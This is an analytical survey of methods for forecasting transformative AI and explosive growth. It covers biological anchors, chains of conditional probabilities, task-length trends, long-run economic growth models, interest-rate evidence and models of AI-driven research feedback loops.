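Cotra's figure for the largest training run was very accurate, and her projection for the price of computation was also roughly right. In 2026 an H100 rented for roughly $17,000 a year. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, it would do about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, compared with the 5 × 10¹⁷ she projected.

She was too cautious about algorithms, and probably about how fast budgets would grow after 2025. If the observed growth rates continue from Grok 4, developers will reach the genome anchor between 2028 and 2031. The later date is hard to take literally because it would require a single training run costing around $1 trillion. A forecaster who thinks budgets will reach a limit should expect a later date, though still well before 2041.

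The largest training runs have used about 500 times as much compute as the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the anchors, without producing transformative AI, so the raw lifetime estimate was too low. The evidence so far doesn't show which of the other anchors is most accurate.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from around 15 per cent to 35 per cent. She had lowered the bar to AI that could automate research and so speed up everything after it. She had also come to think that training with quick feedback, as language models get when they predict the next word, might be enough. Both changes affect her estimate of how much computation is required, which matters more to the date than any of her hardware assumptions.

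### What can a brain tell a forecaster?

Published estimates of the brain's computing power run from Moravec's first estimate of 10¹² operations a second to 10²¹. They differ partly because Moravec estimated the computing power an efficient program would need to do the brain's job, while the higher figures are for imitating more of what the brain's cells do. If performance per dollar rises 41 per cent a year, chips would take 60 years to close this billionfold gap.

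Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method, although he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. *Biological Anchors* describes the dispute. Yudkowsky argued that the compute a machine needs depends on how it works, and that engineers may find a way to produce intelligence whose compute needs are unrelated to those of evolution or the brain. Moravec had encountered an older version of this view in the 1970s, when his adviser John McCarthy maintained that existing computers were powerful enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

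Cotra's model allows for better methods, but only as a smooth fall in the compute requirement. Its defenders can also point out that researchers find methods by running experiments, so cheap compute helps produce the missing ideas. The history of AI since 2012 supports them on the whole, though it doesn't show that the last few ideas will arrive on the same schedule.

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky that the anchors are better for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. He argued that if developers could afford to repeat all the computation of evolution, it would be surprising if they still couldn't build transformative AI. This is a sensible way to read the report, but the bounds barely narrow the date. The upper bound lies beyond 2100 on Cotra's own assumptions, and training runs have already passed the lower one.

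In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, the economist David Roodman mainly criticized the report's "ecumenical" approach to its competing frameworks. Suppose one anchor gives 10³⁰ FLOP and another 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of three factors of ten. If they are rival theories and only one can be right, a forecaster should mix them, which raises the standard deviation to 4.2. If both are noisy measurements of the same quantity, the forecaster should average them, which lowers it to 2.1. Cotra mixed them. That seems right for anchors that contradict each other, but it makes the width of her distribution, and so much of the probability she gave to early dates, depend on weights that nobody can check.

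### Multiplying the odds

Three years later, Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on the same question. Its judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10 and 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argued that it was 0.4 per cent. They listed ten things that must all happen for AI to do most human work for under $25 an hour by that year, and estimated the odds of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

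| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
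| Economic depressions do not | 95% |

The lowest probability, 16 per cent for meeting the $25 limit, again depends on how much computation the brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP a second, which makes computers about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expect chips to improve by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years, or 36 per cent a year, which is close to the actual trend. Their pessimism therefore comes almost entirely from the brain estimate. At Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a single H100 renting for about $2 an hour would already meet the limit. Raising the probability of this step from 16 to 80 per cent would raise the overall probability from 0.4 to 2 per cent.

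The forecasters give chip supply a 46 per cent chance of being sufficient by 2043 because they don't know how many chips the world would need. If 100,000 silicon wafers were enough, making them would be easy. Making a billion by then would be nearly impossible, especially if investors doubted they would make their money back.

Critics of this kind of calculation object that the steps are not independent. If five independent steps each have a 60 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 8 per cent. But suppose AI is equally likely to be easy, with a 90 per cent chance at every step, or hard, with a 30 per cent chance at every step. Each step considered alone still has a 60 per cent chance, but the chance of all five is 30 per cent, because each success is evidence that the remaining steps will be easy too. The chance of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded,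 rises from 60 per cent for the first to 75, 84, 88 and 89 per cent for the rest.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. They say their figures are already conditional, and that they assume a world with AGI would build factories and power plants far faster. They also argue that success makes some steps less likely, since a country that saw a rival about to build AGI might start a war. That second point is a good one, and the easy-or-hard example doesn't account for it. But they give their five technical steps probabilities of 60, 40, 16, 60 and 46 per cent, which show little sign that early success makes the later steps easier. People are bad at imagining how different the world would be after three or four unlikely successes, and multiplying many probabilities turns a small bias in each into a large one in the result.

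The criterion is also very demanding. AI that did all office work but couldn't fix a roof would fail the robot step, even though it would transform the economy. The 0.4 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how likely AI is to automate research, which is what Cotra was forecasting by 2022.

### From compute to measured tasks

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that forecasts had moved from mid-century towards the near term. Compute-based models and prediction markets now centre on the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous survey's median. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the human researchers checked and revised it.

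Sarma and colleagues take some comfort from different forecasting methods moving in the same direction. This should reassure us only a little, because survey respondents, market traders and modellers all saw the same new language models come out. The review is more persuasive on the forecasts' weaknesses. Hardly any forecasts of AGI have reached their predicted dates, so nobody knows whose to trust, and changing the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. People in the same organisation with the same data reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues still count compute trends among the inputs with predictive value, and they want independent researchers to compare influential models with what later happened.

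Some forecasters now start from what AI systems can already do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, and calls this the system's time horizon. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. Forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to estimate when systems will reach a milestone, such as completing a task that would take a person a month.

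Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI systems can complete is attractive because the starting point is observable. Anyone can test this year's systems, but nobody will know how much compute transformative AI takes until someone builds it. Task performance also reflects the combined effect of better chips, larger budgets and better algorithms, so the forecaster doesn't have to project each one. Disagreement about the milestone also changes the forecast less. Suppose the best system handles 16-hour tasks and the milestone is 160 hours. The gap takes 13 months to close if the task length doubles every four months, and 23 months if it doubles every seven. Raising the milestone to 1,600 hours adds only another 13 or 23 months.

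The method also doesn't show whether a system that can finish test tasks can do a job. Tests favour work with a clear right answer, such as programming, and a worker who failed half the time would soon be dismissed. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because systems reach the top score.

The trend in task length also doesn't account for spending. Developers achieved the recent gains while spending far more each year. If budgets stop growing faster than the economy around 2030, extending the trend past that point assumes that something else will make up for the slower growth in spending.

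## Can the history of economic growth date machine intelligence?

Most of the long-run acceleration in world output came with farming and then with industry. If those two changes follow a pattern, a forecaster can estimate when the next one will come. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) looked for such a pattern in 54 estimates of world output over two million years.

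### Growth modes

Hanson describes economic history as a sequence of growth modes. Within each mode, output doubles at a steady pace. A faster mode starts as a small part of the economy, keeps growing at its own rate and eventually dominates.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Begins to dominate | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
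| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |

In this fit, industry takes over from farming very gradually, which is why industry's date is so late and why the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

World output doubled every 224,000 years under foraging, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth was therefore 246 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode of growth brings a similar jump, output will double every nine days (6.3 years ÷ 246) or every 16 days (6.3 years ÷ 144).

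The date is harder to infer. If world output doubled as many times under industry as it did under foraging or farming, the next growth mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson therefore also tried counting only the doublings after a mode begins to dominate. Farming had 7.6 of these. At 6.3 years per doubling, the same number would put the next transition about 48 years after 2020, in 2067. Foraging's 8.9 doublings would put it in 2075.

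These results depend heavily on how the modes are joined. A simpler fit, the sum of four exponential curves, matches the past almost as well. It puts the next transition in 1963, 2032 or 2066, with a new doubling time of 18 days to four years.

Hanson tested both fits on data that stopped in 1900. The simpler one predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred one predicted only 22-fold, because it put the transition to industry in 2060. The preferred fit has also done badly since he published it. It implied that growth in 2020 would be halfway between the rates of farming and industry, or about 5.7 per cent a year. But world output grew by 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020).

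A more serious problem is that only two transitions have occurred. If speed-ups are treated as random draws on a logarithmic scale, the past two, 246 and 144, give a 95 per cent confidence range for the next doubling time of 49 minutes to 12 years. At the upper end, growth would be slower than in the present mode. Some of the earliest data are also doubtful. Roodman found that a prehistoric population figure Hanson used, half a million people, should be almost 10 million on its source's own assumptions.

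In his final version, Hanson claimed only that the record "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within the next century, which is about as much as the record can support. It makes a large jump in growth harder to dismiss as unprecedented, but it doesn't show in which decade one would come or which technology would cause it.

### When growth feeds on itself

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism to explain accelerating growth. More people have more ideas, those ideas improve methods of producing food, and more food supports more people.

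In a simple version of the model, output depends on technology (*A*), population (*P*) and a fixed amount of land:

output = *A* × *P*^α

When income per person rises above subsistence, families have more surviving children until it falls back. Output per person therefore stays constant, which requires population to grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people. Each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, so technology grows in proportion to population. Combining the two steps gives

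**growth rate of population = constant × population**

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the last, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes equally long. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and infinitely many doublings fit within 2,000 years. The curve therefore reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population figures and got a date of Friday 13 November 2026.

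Kremer had some evidence for the mechanism besides the curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. When Europeans reached the other regions, the Old World, which had the most people, had the most advanced technology, and the smallest islands had the least.

Roodman applies a more flexible equation to world output (*Y*):

**growth rate of output = *s* × *Y*^*B* + depreciation + random shocks**

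Depreciation is negative, and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy, with zero meaning no response. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 per cent (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), ignoring depreciation. Earlier researchers mostly fitted smooth curves. Roodman's model gives a range of possible histories, because a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and therefore all later growth.

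| Data | Estimate of *B* | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Output since 1 million BC | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BC | About 0.5 | 2175 |

In the preferred version, the probability that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹. No evidence about human history could justify that much confidence. The number only means that explosion is virtually certain if the equation is correct and continues to hold.

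Roodman takes the infinite output his model predicts as a sign that the model no longer applies, which is how the physicists he cites treat infinities. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the same kind of model produced an explosion followed by a collapse to zero. He concludes only that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

### The loop that broke

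Ignoring shocks and depreciation, the time left on a hyperbolic curve is

years to infinity = 1 ÷ (*B* × current growth rate)

An explosion in 2047 would come 28 years after Roodman's last data point, 2019. With *B* at 0.55, that date implies growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, but the actual rate was under 4. Starting the same curve from the actual rate moves the explosion to about 2069. This later date still assumes that growth will start rising again. Since 1960, each observation in Roodman's series has fallen lower in its predicted range than the one before.

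Falling birth rates are the most likely reason. Women had an average of 5.0 children in the early 1950s and 2.5 in the late 2010s, while output per person rose. Richer societies now have fewer children, so the step in Kremer's loop where more output leads to more people no longer holds.

New ideas have become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues measured, but this alone would not have broken the loop. In an illustrative model where population, capital and skills all grow with output, Roodman finds that growth still accelerates unless each doubling of technology makes research spending more than 500 times less productive. US data suggest a factor of about eight. But if population no longer grows with output, growth slows as ideas get steadily harder to find. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that the most plausible models therefore predict no acceleration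 since 1880, though they can explain the acceleration before then.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both periods in this way and asks whether AI could restore the missing link. If machines could do research, more output would pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas. This is a good reason to take fast growth seriously once such machines exist. But the 2047 estimate comes from a curve that assumes the loop never broke. If AI has to restore the loop, explosive growth would begin some time after AI arrives, and forecasters would need another way to estimate when that will be.

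Roodman's model also treats each period's shock as independent of the last, even though periods of slow growth tend to persist. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion, estimates that accounting for this would delay the predicted explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.

Some economists doubt that even the modern record shows steady percentage growth. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) finds that total factor productivity rises by constant amounts, so its percentage growth slowly declines. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that professional forecasts also fit this pattern. Philippon finds that the yearly increases jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A record with such jumps looks more like Hanson's modes than like a smooth curve, but it is no easier to extrapolate. The gaps between jumps were 180 and 100 years. If the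 next gap had shrunk in the same proportion, another jump would have come in about 1986, but Philippon found none.

### Nordhaus's warning signs

If information technology is going to transform the economy, signs of it should appear in the national accounts beforehand. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what those signs would be. He defines a singularity as growth of more than 20 per cent a year.

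His model produces output from labour and information capital, such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, firms keep shifting towards capital because it is improving fast. Capital takes a growing share of income, and because some output is invested in more capital, growth accelerates. In one simulation, where capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth stays unremarkable for about 70 years and then rises sharply. Wages also rise rapidly, although almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

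Nordhaus ran six tests on US data, most of which ended in 2014 or 2015:

| Expected before a singularity | What the data showed | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Close to one | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s | Failed | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passed | About 2100 |
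| The stock of capital rises ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly | Failed | – |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It did, slowly | Passed | Over a century away |
| Unmeasured IT gains raise productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Failed | – |

Nordhaus based the capital-share date on his simulation, in which growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share reaches 80 per cent. The share was roughly 40 per cent and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would take about 85 years to double. He warns that housing and measurement problems may account for a substantial part of the recent rise, which would make the date later. The version he published in 2021 again concluded that the singularity is not near. By then he had also looked for two other signs of an approaching singularity, faster wage growth and plunging prices for capital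 goods, and found neither.

Newer data don't clearly change any result. US TFP growth had not picked up by 2024, so the productivity test still fails. The result for information capital is the most likely to change, because companies now spend so much on data centres. But chips lose value quickly, so a surge in chip investment raises their share of the capital stock by much less than their share of new spending. The investment boom of 2025 and 2026 is too recent for a fair test.

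The two dates are weak because they come from extending a straight line, while the variables in Nordhaus's own model follow a curve. An economist living in year 40 of his simulation would have seen little cause for alarm, with the takeoff 30 years away. The elasticity may also change. Today's estimates measure how well existing machines replace workers, and an AI system that could do most jobs would be a different kind of capital. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, takes the failed tests as evidence against the model. The tests count against a gradual takeover by ordinary computers that was already under way, but they are much weaker evidence about an invention that hasn't happened yet.

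The tests are still useful for checking other people's forecasts. For growth to pass 20 per cent by 2040 in the way Nordhaus describes, capital's share of income has to rise by about 2.5 percentage points a year from now on, five times the old trend. If it hasn't started rising that fast by 2030, either the date or the mechanism is probably wrong.

### A search of unknown length

Davidson proposed another method in 2021 that needs even less information. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956, when the field got its name, and have not yet succeeded. Davidson asked how likely a forecaster should consider success in the coming years, given little more than that record. He called the answer a semi-informative prior because it uses only a few general facts about the problem.

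The method treats the search as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. Every failure is evidence that the chance is low. If the forecaster gave the first trial a probability of 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the usual rule is

**chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 ÷ (*N* + *n*)**

**chance of success within *m* more trials = *m* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)**

Suppose each year counts as a trial and the chance of success in 1956 was 1 in 300. After 70 failures, from 1956 to 2025, the chance for the next year is 1 in 370, and the chance of success within the next ten years is 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6 per cent. Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance by only about a fifth, because a starting chance of 1 in 300 already made early success unlikely.

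The estimate depends more on the starting value than on the failures. Laplace's rule for estimating an unknown chance sets *N* at 2, which gives 12 per cent for the next decade. It also implies that the researchers of 1956 had an even chance of finishing within a year. A starting value of 1 in 1,000 gives 0.9 per cent for the same decade. Davidson chooses the starting value by asking what would have been a reasonable guess for an ambitious but apparently feasible goal of a serious research field, using other technologies and mathematical problems for comparison. People can reasonably disagree about this guess by a factor of ten.

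Calendar years are a poor measure of effort when the field is growing quickly, so Davidson also defines trials as increases in research or compute. Suppose total research effort has doubled every seven years since 1956. The field would then have gone through ten doublings without success, and a chance of 1 in 300 per year would be roughly 1 in 43 per doubling. If effort now doubles every three and a half years, the next decade contains almost three doublings instead of one and a half, and the chance of success rises to about 5 per cent.

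Compute makes a much bigger difference. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors for training were 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, 17 factors of ten apart. A forecaster who knows nothing more might spread the probability evenly over those 17 factors. The largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, covered the first 2.7 without success, leaving 14.3. If training compute grows 5-fold a year for four years and then 1.6-fold a year for six, once spending can no longer outgrow the economy, it will cover another four. The chance of success in the decade is then 4 ÷ 14.3, or 28 per cent.

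| What counts as a trial | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| A year | 2.6% |
| A doubling of research effort | 5% |
| An increase in training compute | 28% |

All three rows use the same history of failure, so the tenfold spread comes entirely from what each row counts as a failed attempt. There is a good case for using compute, because AI progress has followed it closely, but that case already relies on detailed knowledge of the field. The method is most useful for exposing overconfidence, since it is hard to defend either a one-in-a-million chance for the next decade or a near-certainty from the record of failures alone. As a forecast, it is out of date because it ignores what current systems can do.

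### What lenders expect

Economists can also look for other people's forecasts in market prices. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in 20 years or expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers would have to offer lenders higher rates.

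The standard equation is

**real interest rate = impatience + *θ* × expected growth + yearly risk of catastrophe**

where *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Take impatience of 1 per cent a year, growth of 2 per cent and a *θ* of 1. With no risk of catastrophe, the real rate is 3 per cent. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30 per cent in 20 years' time, a 30-year loan would pay 3 per cent for the first 20 years and 31 per cent for the last ten, an average of 12.3 per cent. Nobody has seen long-term real rates like that in a rich country, so investors plainly don't regard explosive growth within 20 years as certain.

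Chow and colleagues supported the theory with data from many countries, which showed that long-term real interest rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. They concluded that investors were putting little weight on transformative AI arriving within about 30 years, and that anyone who disagreed could profit by betting on higher rates.

Rates are much less informative about a moderate chance, as the same example shows:

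| Investors' probability | 30-year real rate if they expect explosive growth from year 20 | 30-year real rate if they expect extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 12.3% | No one would lend |

A 10 per cent chance of either outcome raises the rate by less than half a percentage point. Lenders value repayment mainly in the ordinary futures where they will need it, and those are still 90 per cent likely. Ageing populations, government borrowing and central banks can easily move real rates by that much. Long-term real rates in the United States rose after 2021, but the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation at the time, so the rise is poor evidence that lenders changed their minds about AI.

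The theory also assumes that lenders would share in the growth. If AI made a few shareholders rich while most workers feared for their jobs, the workers might save more, which would lower interest rates. Investors may also be wrong, and correcting a mispriced 30-year bond is risky because a trader who is right about 2045 can still go bankrupt in 2030. Chow and colleagues answer that the trader only has to wait until other investors agree. That is a fair point, but it means the trader has to predict when investors will change their minds about AI, rather than when AI will arrive.

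In 2025 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried a sharper test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracking US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had convinced investors that explosive growth or catastrophe was more likely, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. Because the test looks at short periods, it avoids most of the slow influences on interest rates. But there were only a handful of major releases, and prices respond to surprises, so a model that was impressive but slightly worse than investors expected would also lower yields.

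## Could AI speed up the progress of chips and of AI itself?

AI developers already use their own systems to write code and run experiments, so better AI can speed up the work that produces its successors. Most forecasts of machine intelligence assume instead that people do the research. If the feedback from AI to AI research became strong enough, progress would keep accelerating even without more researchers, and forecasts based on past trends would give dates that are too late.

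### Three feedback loops

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods and other programs. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

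| Loop | Main delay | Physical limit | Chance that this loop alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments and training runs | The least compute that a task can take | 50% |
| Chip technology | Manufacturing the new chips | The size of atoms and the energy per operation | 65% |
| Chip production | Building factories and power stations | Raw materials and energy | 80% |

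The percentages are rough guesses by Davidson and colleagues, who assume that AI already does all the work and that nobody slows it down, through regulation or otherwise.

The software loop has the shortest delay because developers can run better software on chips they already own. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, training each new generation of AI could still take months. A better chip design is useful only once factories have made the chips in quantity. New technology nodes have arrived every two to four years, and the largest data centres take about two years to build.

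Chip production needs robots as well as intelligence. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so their numbers would grow at a steady percentage rate even if the robots never improved. Any improvement in the robots would make growth accelerate, unless scarce materials became harder to extract.

### When feedback becomes acceleration

The idea production function, used earlier to measure the returns to chip research, also gives the threshold for acceleration:

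growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the technology, so that *R* = *kA*. Then

**growth rate of *A* = *c* × *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)**

Each doubling of the technology doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, which is the same as *r* = λ/β being above one.

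| *r* (with λ equal to one) | Length of each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 1.2 | 89% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 200% |

Automating research is therefore not enough to make progress accelerate. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replies that it might not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. With an *r* of 0.5, for example, each doubling would take twice as long as the last even if AI did all the research.

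### How far chips clear the threshold

With an *r* near 5, chips are well above the threshold. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take 14 months, and infinitely many doublings would take less than five years. Physical limits would stop this long before then, and several other things would slow it down.

Some research inputs, such as laboratories and tasks that only people can do, don't grow with the technology. Suppose a share *s* of research effort, measured by cost, comes from AI and the rest stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and the fixed inputs is one, the threshold becomes *s* × *r* > 1. Davidson and colleagues assume that thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs to chip research, which reduces the effective *r* from 5 to 3.

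They then double the figure to 6, because cheaper chips also let developers train more capable models. Finally, they cut it to about 4, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. The doubling is the most doubtful step, because it assumes that a model trained with twice the compute does twice as much research per calculation. Without the doubling, the same proportional cut would leave an *r* of about 2.

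Factories add a delay, because AI researchers can run only on chips that already exist. The next table assumes that *r* is 5, that each generation of chips takes two years, and that AI always runs on the latest finished generation.

| Improvement in chip performance | First generation | Second | Third | Total after six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research | 2× | 3.2× | 12× | 77× |
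| AI provides 60 per cent of research effort | 2× | 2.4× | 3.4× | 17× |
| Steady doubling | 2× | 2× | 2× | 8× |

Progress still accelerates in the middle row, but over years instead of months. Even that pace requires developers to replace all their chips every two years. The row also leaves out the time that physical experiments take. AI could choose better experiments and interpret the results faster, but it would still have to wait for a factory to make the test wafers.

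*r* will also fall as chips approach physical limits. With AI providing 60 per cent of the effort, acceleration stops once *r* drops below about 1.7. For AI chips, *r* is still above that level, but for general-purpose chips it has fallen below it on one official index. *r* could fall below it for AI chips too when designers run out of one-time gains such as tensor cores.

### Returns to software research

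Software is much closer to the threshold. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimates of *r* for four kinds of program, based on how much less compute each needs for the same result:

| Software | *r* |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |

Better software also lets AI do new things, which raises the estimate, while limited compute for experiments lowers it. After adjusting for both, Davidson and colleagues report a central value of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. A review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gives a range of 0.5 to 2. Cunningham and colleagues get 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year.

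These estimates can't show whether software alone would accelerate. They are also hard to interpret because compute grew along with the number of researchers. Douglas and Verstyuk find that capital has a weight of only 0.20 and labour 0.80 in US research organisations generally. That would explain why AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years while computing power doubled every two. Leading AI developers depend more on compute. Researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model, by one estimate. Some of the progress attributed to researchers by simply counting them may therefore be due to their computers.

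Software improvements will eventually approach a limit too. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this as falling returns, which turn acceleration into a slowdown. For some programs the limit is already close. If a program uses half of a chip's peak speed, better code can make it at most twice as fast. If AI nearly eliminates half the cost of a training run but cannot reduce the other half, the total cost falls by almost half at most. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven gains to produce growth spurts that may stall.

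The loops can also reinforce one another. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the loops' *r* values add up, so software and chip technology, each with an *r* of 0.6, would accelerate together, although neither would alone. The contribution from chips would come years after the one from software.

### Can more researchers make up for limited compute?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take compute. If a developer suddenly had a million AI researchers and no extra chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments. Whether this would stop an acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for explosive growth in software when compute is fixed:

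| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above one | *r* > 1 |
| One | Labour's weight × *r* > 1 |
| Below one | Each improvement makes the next easier to find (β below zero) |

They think the last condition is implausible because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers and compute use for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If developers use much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and labor are good substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which is high enough for an explosion.

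Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at nearly the scale of the largest training runs. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two answers differ because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. A unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, but an experiment near the frontier became more expensive. Over the same period, spending shifted from wages towards compute. This shift looks like substitution of compute for labour if the input is a unit of compute, which was getting cheaper, but like dependence on compute if the input is a near-frontier experiment, which was getting more expensive.

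The data are too weak to decide between the two. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

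The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of one in their theory, although the margin of error includes one.

An elasticity slightly below one may not matter for a long time. If labour and compute have equal weight and compute is fixed, an unlimited supply of AI researchers can speed up software progress by at most

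**2^(σ/(1−σ))**

where σ is the elasticity.

| Elasticity (σ) | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.7 | 5× |
| 0.83 | 30× |
| 0.9 | 500× |

Epoch AI has argued for a low limit from a study of US manufacturing that found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital. Davidson disagrees in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and thinks the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and one. Manufacturing studies typically compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automated research could multiply labour thousands of times. These studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And more efficient algorithms let a developer run more experiments on the same chips.

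A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that the largest models grow as fast as software improves. Davidson replies that training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is his best evidence, but developers also hired many more researchers in those years, which may have made up for running fewer experiments.

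The history of individual discoveries is just as disputed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gains to changes that work better at larger scale. A participant in the discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* objects that researchers first found three of the largest gains, including the transformer, in experiments that would take about an hour on one H100. Finding these ideas took little compute, but someone still had to learn which of many such ideas would work at full scale. If researchers can predict that from small experiments, compute is much less of a bottleneck.

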